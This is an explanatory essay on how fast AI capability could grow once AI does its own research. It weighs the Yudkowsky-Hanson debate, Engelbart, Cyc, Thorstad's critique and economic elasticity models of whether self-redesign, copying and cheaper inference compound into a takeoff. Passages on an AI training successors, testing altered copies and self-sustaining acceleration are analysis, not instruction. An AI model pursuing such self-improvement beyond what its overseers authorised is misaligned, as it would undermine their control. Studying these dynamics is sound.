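Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that people or the AI itself put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Running more copies increases optimisation power, and so does a better design, because it makes each copy's effort more effective.

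Suppose the AI does nearly all of the design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels out the added optimisation power, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, intelligence still increases, but by less each year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

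Past technology gives no clear answer about which of these to expect. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers computing, where costs have fallen exponentially. Costs in many industries fall as producers gain experience, but production usually has to more than double before costs halve. Steady progress over time may therefore come from rapidly growing effort, and technological progress outside the industry may also explain part of it, so a falling price does not show that recalcitrance is falling.

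Chalmers and Bostrom both recast Yudkowsky's argument as a question about returns. An AI that can redesign itself will gain a great deal if its ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Economists now write the return, k, as a product of elasticities, so they can estimate parts of it from data.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence that returns to better design are high. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. The two species still share about 95 percent of their genetic material, and their brains have the same main parts. The human brain is roughly four times as large, and the difference is even greater in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, which no number of chimpanzees could have done. If two AI researchers can differ this much,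 no number of copies of the weaker one will replace the stronger.

Yudkowsky thinks that humans' advantage comes mostly from how their brains work rather than from the fourfold difference in brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if a larger brain of the old kind had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner. He also points out that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, evolution could have saved the energy. Instead brains grew, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

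Evolution also gives some evidence that improvements did not become drastically less useful as brains became more advanced. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the species. In a population of 100,000, the spread takes about 770 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06 percent and the spread takes about 77,000 generations. The human line had only a few hundred thousand generations to develop, so a long series of mutations with tiny benefits would have produced very little.

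However, this argument is about offspring, not intelligence. If people strongly preferred clever mates, a slight mental advantage could have led to many more children. An AI that is slightly better at research gets no such advantage. Yudkowsky grants this point but doubts that it explains the whole record.

Computer chess gives a more direct comparison of design with hardware, and in this case better design outweighed a large disadvantage in hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second by Yudkowsky's figures. About a decade later, the program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a desktop computer with about a fifth of that speed. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent of the available points in their games. The two ratings come from different sets of opponents, so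 the exact gap is uncertain. Human programmers made the improvements, and chess is much narrower than research.

### Was evolution trying to produce engineers?

Christiano objected to the chimpanzee comparison in 2018. Evolution favoured animals that survived and had offspring, and being bad at engineering does not hurt a chimpanzee's chances of either. Once toolmaking, language and planning began to improve those chances, there were probably many easy improvements that had not yet been selected for, so humans could pull ahead quickly. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find the easy improvements as they go, and a later system should not make a comparable leap.

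One reply is that the change was just as large, even if the objection explains why it was fast. A good engineer is still worth more than any number of chimpanzees, whatever evolution favoured. Yudkowsky also argues that the objection's premise supports the opposite conclusion, because if evolution produced scientists without selecting for scientific ability, an AI that aims directly at better research should be able to do much more. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot predators, and they write programs with brains adapted largely to understanding other people.

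Christiano's objection still removes one reason to expect a sudden leap. How much an AI can still gain by redesigning itself depends on what its developers have missed. They can train for abilities they can test, such as writing code that runs, but an ability such as choosing promising research questions is harder to score and may have received much less attention.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AI will make a large jump in progress. It was published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. The review measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Large jumps are extremely rare in other technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to make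 one, although it considers the question open.

### How much of the human advantage is culture?

A second objection is that individual brains explain only part of human success. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and language lets each generation start with much of what earlier ones learned. No single person could have gone from stone tools to electricity. Humans may owe most of their lead to a single change, becoming able to build up knowledge over generations. An AI could not make this change again, because it would start with the knowledge humans have already collected.

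Yudkowsky answers that culture and intelligence depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, he thinks they would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have gone very far in sharing knowledge. People pass on what they know slowly, whereas AIs might transfer whole skills at once. Better sharing continued to help after the first step, since printing brought large benefits thousands of years after the invention of writing. But he admits that the first step could have been worth more than all the later ones combined, and that historical growth rates can hardly settle the matter.

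A related argument is that humans have already crossed the most important threshold by becoming able to think about anything. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out any computation by hand, including a simulation of von Neumann's brain. Yudkowsky replies that someone who did this would still not understand what the simulated von Neumann understood. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests that minds could exist that grasp ideas no human can.

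The reply about sharing skills supports copying as well as redesign. If humans got ahead largely because many minds could pool their knowledge, a large population of AI copies that share everything they learn has the same advantage to a greater degree. The comparison with chimpanzees would then be weaker evidence about the value of better design, since chimpanzees lack most of what makes a large population useful.

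Kasparov's 1999 chess match against "the World" illustrates how one better player could beat many weaker ones working together. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, coordinated by four young chess stars, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The World played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and he accepted that this weakened the evidence considerably. Most of the voters also lacked the skill to help much, and the best players could not pass theirs on. Copies of a strong AI player would all have that skill from the start.

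## Why might redesign add little beyond more copies?

A sceptic can accept that Kasparov was worth more than thousands of weaker players and still doubt that an AI could improve itself that much. The improvements it finds might be small, or most of its improvements might come from outsiders. Hanson has long defended this view. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written for the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

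### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and this can form a loop, as when engineers use computers to design chips for better computers. UberTool has found a set of tools with unusually short and strong loops. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, using each better tool to work on the rest. It will sell a few minor patents but keep everything important to itself. Once its costs are low enough, it will reveal itself and dominate most industries.

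Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. An AI project that hopes to improve itself in private until it surpasses everyone else has much the same plan, and Hanson saw no reason to find it more believable.

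The closest real case is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team saw how powerful computers were earlier than almost anyone, and it spent years using its own tools to build better ones. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

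Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled to the future and seen modern software. Besides a few key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Hanson later compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth an estimated $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, but nobody fully understands why that organisation works so well. Few people expect a planner to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city that is suddenly far better than all the others. Hanson expects minds to improve gradually too, because they also have many parts that depend on one another.

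Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop never improved the brain itself. If Engelbart expected cut-and-paste to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into fighting the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent, because most of the work happens in the writer's head. Inventing tools is also mostly mental work, so k, the further gain that each gain brings, stays far below 1.

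Engelbart's team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it depends on, making the group 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thinks the result would differ if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work outsiders did for it.

This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it applies to an AI lab only if the lab's AI does a small share of the research the lab relies on, which may not be the case. Doubling the AI's productivity adds 10 percent to the total if the AI does 10 percent of that research, and 90 percent if it does 90 percent.

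The point about small insights counts against a sudden leap by a small team, but not against redesign in general. A thousand improvements of half a percent each would compound to make an AI nearly 150 times as productive. People need a large community to find that many, but a lab with hundreds of thousands of copies would have a sort of community, in which every copy both builds the tools and uses them. If those copies found small improvements about as well as the outside world does, Hanson's argument would be much weaker. It would still carry some weight if many of the insights came from users with problems that the lab's copies never meet, such as nurses or factory managers.

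Having more people doesn't always make up for a lack of talent, either. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Windows Vista shutdown menu. 43 people at Microsoft had a say in it, and after more than a year of debate they had produced a couple of hundred lines of code and a very ordinary menu. Yudkowsky thinks one excellent designer would have done better.

Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the list. One condition was "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. If AI design turned out to be lumpy, one lab could gain a great deal from a single discovery.

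### Is ability mostly a matter of knowledge?

An AI might also gain little from redesign because its abilities come mainly from what it knows. Hanson took this argument from Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had stalled after rewriting its own rules. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, but Lenat concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they start out knowing so little. In Lenat's next project, Cyc, people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, in the hope that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Lenat and a colleague, R. V. Guha, wrote in 1993 that a lack of content was holding AI back and that tinkering with the architecture could improve it only so much.

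Hanson found it plausible that architecture matters little, in which case an AI that rewrites its architecture won't gain much. To illustrate with made-up exponents (Hanson gave none), suppose ability is proportional to K^0.9 × A^0.1, where K is the amount of knowledge and A is the quality of the architecture. Ten times as much knowledge would then make the AI about eight times as capable, but an architecture ten times as good would make it only 26 percent more capable.

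Yudkowsky denied that Cyc had much knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced every English word in it with a random string of letters, almost nothing would connect its statements with the world. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. On this view, facts are of little use to a mind that lacks the machinery to understand them. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, Hanson answered that random strings would ruin a person's conversation too, and that computers can already do many things no chimpanzee can learn.

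The later history of AI gives both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. Researchers built today's language models with a general learning method and almost no hand-entered facts, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the machinery has to come first. But the method needed an enormous amount of human writing to learn from (DeepSeek used trillions of tokens for V4-Pro), which fits Hanson's view that content matters a great deal.

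The formula above also treats knowledge and architecture as separate, but a better learner gets more out of the same text. If an architecture ten times as good also let the AI extract three times as much knowledge from its data, the AI would become more than three times as capable, rather than 26 percent more capable.

An AI can also sometimes produce its own training data, if there is a reliable way to check it. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Self-play cannot show how a new drug affects patients, so Hanson's argument is strongest for knowledge that must come from the outside world. AI research is a mixed case, because most of its experiments run on computers but can be expensive. The argument would fail there only if an AI could learn much more from the data it has, or generate good new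 data without too many expensive experiments.

### Should an AI specialise and buy the rest?

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on future technology, looked at why programs meant to improve themselves had always stopped improving. This had happened for so long that some researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall rejected that conclusion and gave science as a counterexample. A single scientist has a limited memory and may become set in his ways, but the scientific community keeps learning because other people try different approaches.

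Hall therefore expected no runaway improvement until there was a community of AIs, each as good as a research scientist. A very fast AI of average human intelligence might just get a lot of work done. On this view, copying is a precondition for redesign, and Hall inferred that takeoff would be slower than many people feared.

Part of that inference now looks weak. In 2007 Hall thought that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, so a community of them seemed a long way off. Today the chips that train a model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it as soon as training ends. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well. The need for variety is harder to dismiss, because a scientific community escapes its mistakes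 through its members' different biases, and copies of one model all share the same biases.

The following year Hall added an economic argument. A new AI would need chips, electricity, buildings and other things, and at first it would be no better at making most of them than the companies that already make them. If it tried to improve everything by itself, it would fall behind suppliers whose products get better every year. It would do better to specialise in what it does best, sell that and buy the rest, but then its progress would depend on everyone else's.

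Hanson had argued similarly in a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, that people who imagine the future tend to forget how much everyone relies on trade. For example, they picture self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He guesses that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because the computer industry depends on a supply chain of chip factories.

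One prediction in Hanson's essay has not held up. The essay suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for human in conversation. General-purpose language models learned to hold such conversations first. In this case, specialised parts that depend on one another did not beat general ability, though the companies that make the models still buy their chips from specialists.

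Hall has also complained that many stories of overnight takeoff are circular, because the AI in them already needs "hyperhuman" ability (Hall's term in *Kinds of Minds* for something close to superintelligence) to make its first big improvements. But human researchers improve AI all the time without being hyperhuman. An AI at their level could presumably do the same work, so Hall's complaint is really about how fast the first steps would be.

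Benjamin Hoffman, a writer who has studied models of takeoff, turned the choice between trade and self-improvement into a small mathematical model. An AI has two inputs, hardware (H), which it can buy, and software (S), which it has to design for itself. Its intelligence is

I = H^a × S^b

where a and b measure how much each input matters. The AI spends a fraction s of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware, and each input grows in proportion to the effort behind it. Intelligence grows fastest when

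s = b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the AI should divide its effort equally between redesigning itself and doing paid work to buy hardware. The price of hardware doesn't change this split, because it has two effects that cancel out. When hardware is expensive, an hour of paid work buys fewer chips, but the AI also has fewer chips to begin with, so each extra one helps more.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and all three quantities start at 1. Let one period be the time the AI would need, at its starting ability, to double either its software or its hardware if it worked on nothing else. After ten periods, an AI that only redesigned itself would be 6 times as intelligent as at the start, and so would an AI that only bought hardware. An AI that divided its effort equally would be about 148 times as intelligent, so under these assumptions it would be a serious mistake for an AI to work only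 on its own code.

However, the model doesn't show that redesign matters little. If b were three times as large as a, the AI should spend three-quarters of its effort on redesign. Growth is exponential if a and b add up to 1, faster than exponential if they add up to more, and slower if they add up to less.

Hoffman also considered an AI project that can borrow. Investors can then pay for the hardware, and the AI can spend all its effort on software, because algorithms that nobody else has cannot be bought. AI companies already raise money this way. So an AI could follow Hall's advice about chips and electricity and still devote itself entirely to redesign, as long as investors keep paying and the best algorithms are not for sale. If labs instead licensed their algorithms to one another, an AI might find it cheaper to buy improvements than to work on itself, and probably no lab would get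 far ahead.

### Can an AI understand itself well enough to improve itself?

Editing code is much easier than brain surgery, but the researcher Max Daniel thinks this may not mean that an AI will improve itself more easily than people can. In physical terms, rearranging the contents of a memory chip is not obviously easier than rearranging matter in a brain. Programming is easier because people have invented programming languages, which let them describe what a machine should do in terms they can understand. They could invent these languages because the programs were far simpler than the people who wrote them.

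An AI that tries to edit its own mind is working on something as complex as itself. It may have a trillion weights and no way to turn a goal such as better judgement about experiments into changes to the right weights. Even with full access to its own workings, it could find them as hard to edit as people find their own brains.

The economist Bryan Caplan observed on Econlib in 2013 that clever people don't seem to make themselves cleverer, and neither do people who spend their careers studying intelligence. One reader replied that people have no good way to modify their brains, whereas an AI might have access to its source code. If Daniel is right, that access alone would make little difference.

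But an AI could train a successor without understanding its own weights, just as human researchers already train models whose weights they don't understand. It would only have to understand the training program. A basic one for a language model takes a few hundred lines of code, and the programs that labs use are much longer but still ordinary code. Daniel compares the difficulty of editing weights directly to that of making a specific change to an adult's brain, which people cannot do even though they know a fair amount about child development and the effects of education. Training a successor is more like improving how children are taught.

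Improving an AI is also much quicker than improving a school. A primary school reform may take twenty years to show its full results, while a small training run can take hours. Daniel agreed that AI would probably get faster feedback, unless it depended on slow events in the real world. Another participant pointed out that an AI could also test many altered copies of itself at once. Existing systems that rewrite their own code rely on tests in a similar way.

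An AI that doesn't fully understand itself can't tell in advance which changes to its design will help. It might have to test a hundred ideas before training a successor, when with perfect self-understanding it could simply pick the best one. The AI can do without that understanding if small tests that need little compute predict well what will happen in a large model. Otherwise, each improvement may require a great deal of compute, which the lab might do better to use for running more copies.

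### Do the improvements get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges an assumption behind most arguments for hard takeoff. He argues that the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". One of these is Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further gain, will fall rapidly.

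Bostrom based this on past progress in hardware and software, which suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If human effort stayed constant over that time, recalcitrance must have halved each time intelligence doubled. If an AI then replaced the human researchers and at first did as much work as they did, each doubling of its intelligence would double its effort and halve recalcitrance again. The first doubling would take about 13 months, the second six and a half, and the third just over three, so in theory its intelligence would become infinite after 26 months.

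Thorstad rejects the starting point, arguing that exponential improvements in hardware over the last fifty years brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence, according to an online *Summary* of the paper. If so, recalcitrance has been rising. Suppose each doubling of compute adds one point to an AI's ability. Going from 10 points to 20 would take about a thousand times as much compute, and going from 20 to 30 would take a thousand times more than that. An AI with 20 points might be twice as good at research as one with 10, but that would do little to offset a thousandfold increase in the compute required.

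As with IQ scores, however, whether the gains are shrinking depends on the scale. If a chess program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating rises at a steady rate, but its odds against a given opponent grow exponentially, because every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. The scale that matters for takeoff would measure how much research an AI gets done.

A bigger problem with using this evidence to argue that redesign adds little beyond copies is that the evidence is about hardware. If extra hardware has brought smaller and smaller gains, it may be a poor way to get a more capable AI, and a better design could be worth more by comparison. Measured returns to research are more useful for the separate question of whether design improvements also become harder to find.

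Yudkowsky cites the timing of human evolution, as well as the spread of small mutations, as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. But this is only weak evidence about returns beyond human intelligence.

Caplan argues more generally that self-reinforcing processes always level off. This is probably true of AI too, since no physical process can grow forever. But the limit could be far above human ability. One reader replied to Caplan that cheap chess software had already passed the best human players. An AI that levelled off at a thousand times the research ability of a human lab would already have gone through a takeoff.

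Thorstad's argument therefore depends on whether improvements become harder to find faster than the AI's ability to do research grows. If each improvement doubled the AI's research output and made the next improvement 50 percent harder to find, each one would take 25 percent less time than the one before. If each improvement instead made the next three times as hard to find, each one would take 50 percent longer.

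## How many copies is a better design worth, and when does the gain compound?

Economists compare inputs by their elasticities. An input's elasticity is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent. If a bakery makes 0.7 percent more bread when it hires 1 percent more bakers, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.7. If the elasticity is the same for bakeries of every size, doubling the bakers multiplies the bread by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. The exponent used to calculate the parallelisation penalty is the same kind of elasticity, with researchers in place of bakers.

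Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose 1 percent more training compute makes a model 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability raises its research output by 0.3 percent. Then 1 percent more training compute raises research output by 0.6 percent. A chain like this can express the gains from redesign and from copying in the same units, as long as someone can measure capability.

One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the relative difficulty of the benchmarks from models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. This lets the index compare models released years apart, even if the newer one gets nearly everything right on the older tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.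 When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The exchange rate between ability and copies

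Cunningham and colleagues put copies and capability into one formula for effective AI labour:

N = K × C^γ

N is the number of effective AI researchers. K is the inference compute that runs them, which determines how many copies of a given model can run. C is capability, defined as e (about 2.72) to the power of the ECI score. The exponent γ measures how much capability counts relative to copies, and is estimated at about 0.15 to 0.3.

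With this definition of C, each extra ECI point multiplies effective labour by e^γ, which is between 1.16 and 1.35. If a model improved by one point, 100,000 copies of it would do the work of 116,000 to 135,000 copies of the old one. The uncertainty grows quickly with larger gains, so a ten-point improvement would be worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many copies.

To compare a redesign with running more copies, we also need to know how many points the redesign adds. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much for a model as doubling its training compute. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e. A doubling therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, which is equivalent to running 2.0 to 3.9 times as many copies. Doubling algorithmic efficiency thus does about as much as doubling the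 number of copies at the low end of that range, and nearly as much as quadrupling it at the high end.

This doesn't show which doubling is easier to get. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which would be worth 2.9 to 8.5 times as many copies. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, enough to run 3.3 times as many copies. At recent rates, better algorithms have contributed about as much as more chips, and perhaps more. But human researchers found most of those algorithms, so although the comparison shows what redesign is worth, it doesn't show how much of it an AI could do alone.

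The figure of 6.5 points looks reasonable. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which by that figure should have added 16 to 18 points a year. The actual gain was close, at 14 points a year, although models without reasoning gained only 6.

The evidence for the value of γ is much weaker. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of techniques that let a developer spend less on training a model and more on running it, or the reverse. The tradeoff varied by technique and type of task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, summarises the result as saving a factor of about 10 in training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Those inference factors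 are 10¹ and 10², and dividing the exponents by 6.5 gives the range for γ. Valuing a redesign means multiplying by 6.5 again, which undoes the division, so the ECI drops out of the exchange rate. The figure of "2.0 to 3.9 times as many copies" therefore restates a 2023 rule of thumb in different units.

Later evidence partly supports it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, MIRI found that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the better-trained model reached with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many tokens, which implies that doubling training compute is worth 2.2 times as many copies. But a model trained with more compute is usually also larger, so each token takes more compute to generate. By Epoch AI's rule that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of its training compute, ten times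 the training compute means about three times as much compute per token. A better algorithm can avoid this increase, which makes redesign more efficient than a bigger training run.

Other evidence suggests a lower rate, at least for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses Ord's observation about scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. On those figures, doubling this training is worth only as much as running 1.4 times as many copies. Epoch AI is reluctant to conclude much from this because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

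Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a lab that spends 10²⁶ operations on training a model and the same amount on running it. The lab can double its output by running twice as many copies, or by training a better model with twice the compute and running it on the same hardware as before. Both plans take 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. But this trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before returns diminish, so even a trillion copies of a 2019 chatbot probably couldn't design a better AI.

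The formula leaves out the work lost during retraining. If a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency but has to retrain for 90 days on chips that could have been running copies, then at this exchange rate it makes up the lost work in one to three months. This estimate doesn't include the experiments needed to find the redesign.

The formula applies the same parallelisation penalty to copies and ability, so the penalty does not affect the exchange rate between them. If a better researcher repeats less of other people's work than an additional researcher would, these figures somewhat understate the value of redesign.

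### Redesigns that only make copies

Some redesigns reduce the compute an AI needs to run without changing its abilities, so the gain is more copies. In the formula, halving the compute per copy doubles K and leaves C unchanged.

Someone who expects a soft takeoff could therefore say that research sped up because there were more researchers, while someone who expects a hard takeoff could say of the same event that the AI improved itself. The description matters less for the speed of takeoff than how soon these copies arrive and what they can do. Unlike copies that need new chips, they can run as soon as the software works and then look for further ways to save compute.

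Cunningham and colleagues treat making AI cheaper to run as a separate feedback loop. Its strength adds to the main loop's, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, so the two together could start a self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop alone were slightly too weak. They think the extra loop is currently weak, because AI agents given more compute to search for improvements soon stop finding them.

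### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose a lab has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute, and a redesign raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent. Capability rises by some percentage as a result, which raises research effort by some percentage, which in the long run raises algorithmic efficiency again. If this second gain is larger than the original 1 percent, progress keeps speeding up. The condition is therefore

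(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, and their product is the k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, in a form that people can try to measure.

The return to research already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In the standard economic model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to

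R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, λ reflects the parallelisation penalty, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. One percent more effort speeds up growth by λ percent at first. Efficiency then climbs above its old path, which makes further ideas harder to find, and the extra growth fades once efficiency is λ/β percent higher than it would have been. The return to research is therefore λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1.2, for example, doubling research effort eventually makes efficiency about 41 percent higher.

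The table shows how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency would take if the first took six months and β were 1.

| Product | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 months | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

If the product is below 1, progress continues but slows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

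A product below 1 can still matter a great deal, because labs keep adding people and chips. If the product is 0.6, each 1 percent they add from outside leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. The feedback would eventually make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without it, so a takeoff could be quick by historical standards without sustaining itself.

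A product above 1 may not last, either. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, overall efficiency at most doubles. Other gains have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's top speed can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that ends when the easy improvements run out.

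### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. Capability's response to efficiency is 6.5. For the product of the return to research and the two responses to pass 1, research effort's response to capability has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research that much more productive.

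They estimate the actual figure at 0.09. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6.

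This is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Research effort also depends on compute as well as on engineers' productivity. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by only 59 percent, and the product falls to about 0.19.

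But 0.09 is an average, and the response has probably been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. METR (2026) reports that two of the paper's co-authors consider the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

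There is a second way to estimate research effort's response to capability, which connects it with the exchange rate. A lab that spends its money well will keep moving funds to whichever input helps most, until the last dollar does equally well everywhere. At that point, an input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If running AI researchers takes 20 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more effective AI labour raises research effort by 0.2 percent. The condition becomes

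(return to research) × (6.5 × γ) × (AI labour's share of research spending) > 1

The middle term, 6.5 × γ, is the exchange rate expressed as the number of times a lab would have to double its copies to match one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. It lies between about 1 and 2. The number of copies a better design is worth therefore affects whether gains compound, but it is only one of three factors. With a return to research of 1 and the highest value of γ, the lab would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI for gains to compound. With the lowest value of γ, even spending the entire budget on running AI would fall slightly short.

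The labs do not publish this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have been below 1 percent at the start.

Naam, drawing on the same model, estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues get 0.6 from the engineers' reports. The spending formula gives almost exactly Naam's range if AI labour takes a tenth of the research budget. Counting only a third of the engineers' fourfold gain also brings the product into that range. The two estimates therefore differ in how much of the research effort they attribute to AI labour, and both would rise if labs handed more of their research to AI.

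### What if AI did all the research?

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI already does every task in AI research. Their measure, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. A gain in ability counts as one doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

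They illustrate r with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers halve the compute an AI needs, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings get slower and r is 0.63. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings get faster, r is 1.7, and in theory the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months. None of these AIs is cleverer than the first, so redesign could produce an explosion even if it only allowed more copies to run.

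The infinity comes from the equations. By the twentieth doubling, the AIs would have to find, test and install a twofold improvement in about six hours. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time from one AI to its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time has a lower limit, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

Eth and Davidson base their value for r mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of how algorithms improved as the number of human researchers grew. The central figure is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They conclude that r is probably above 1 for AI software today.

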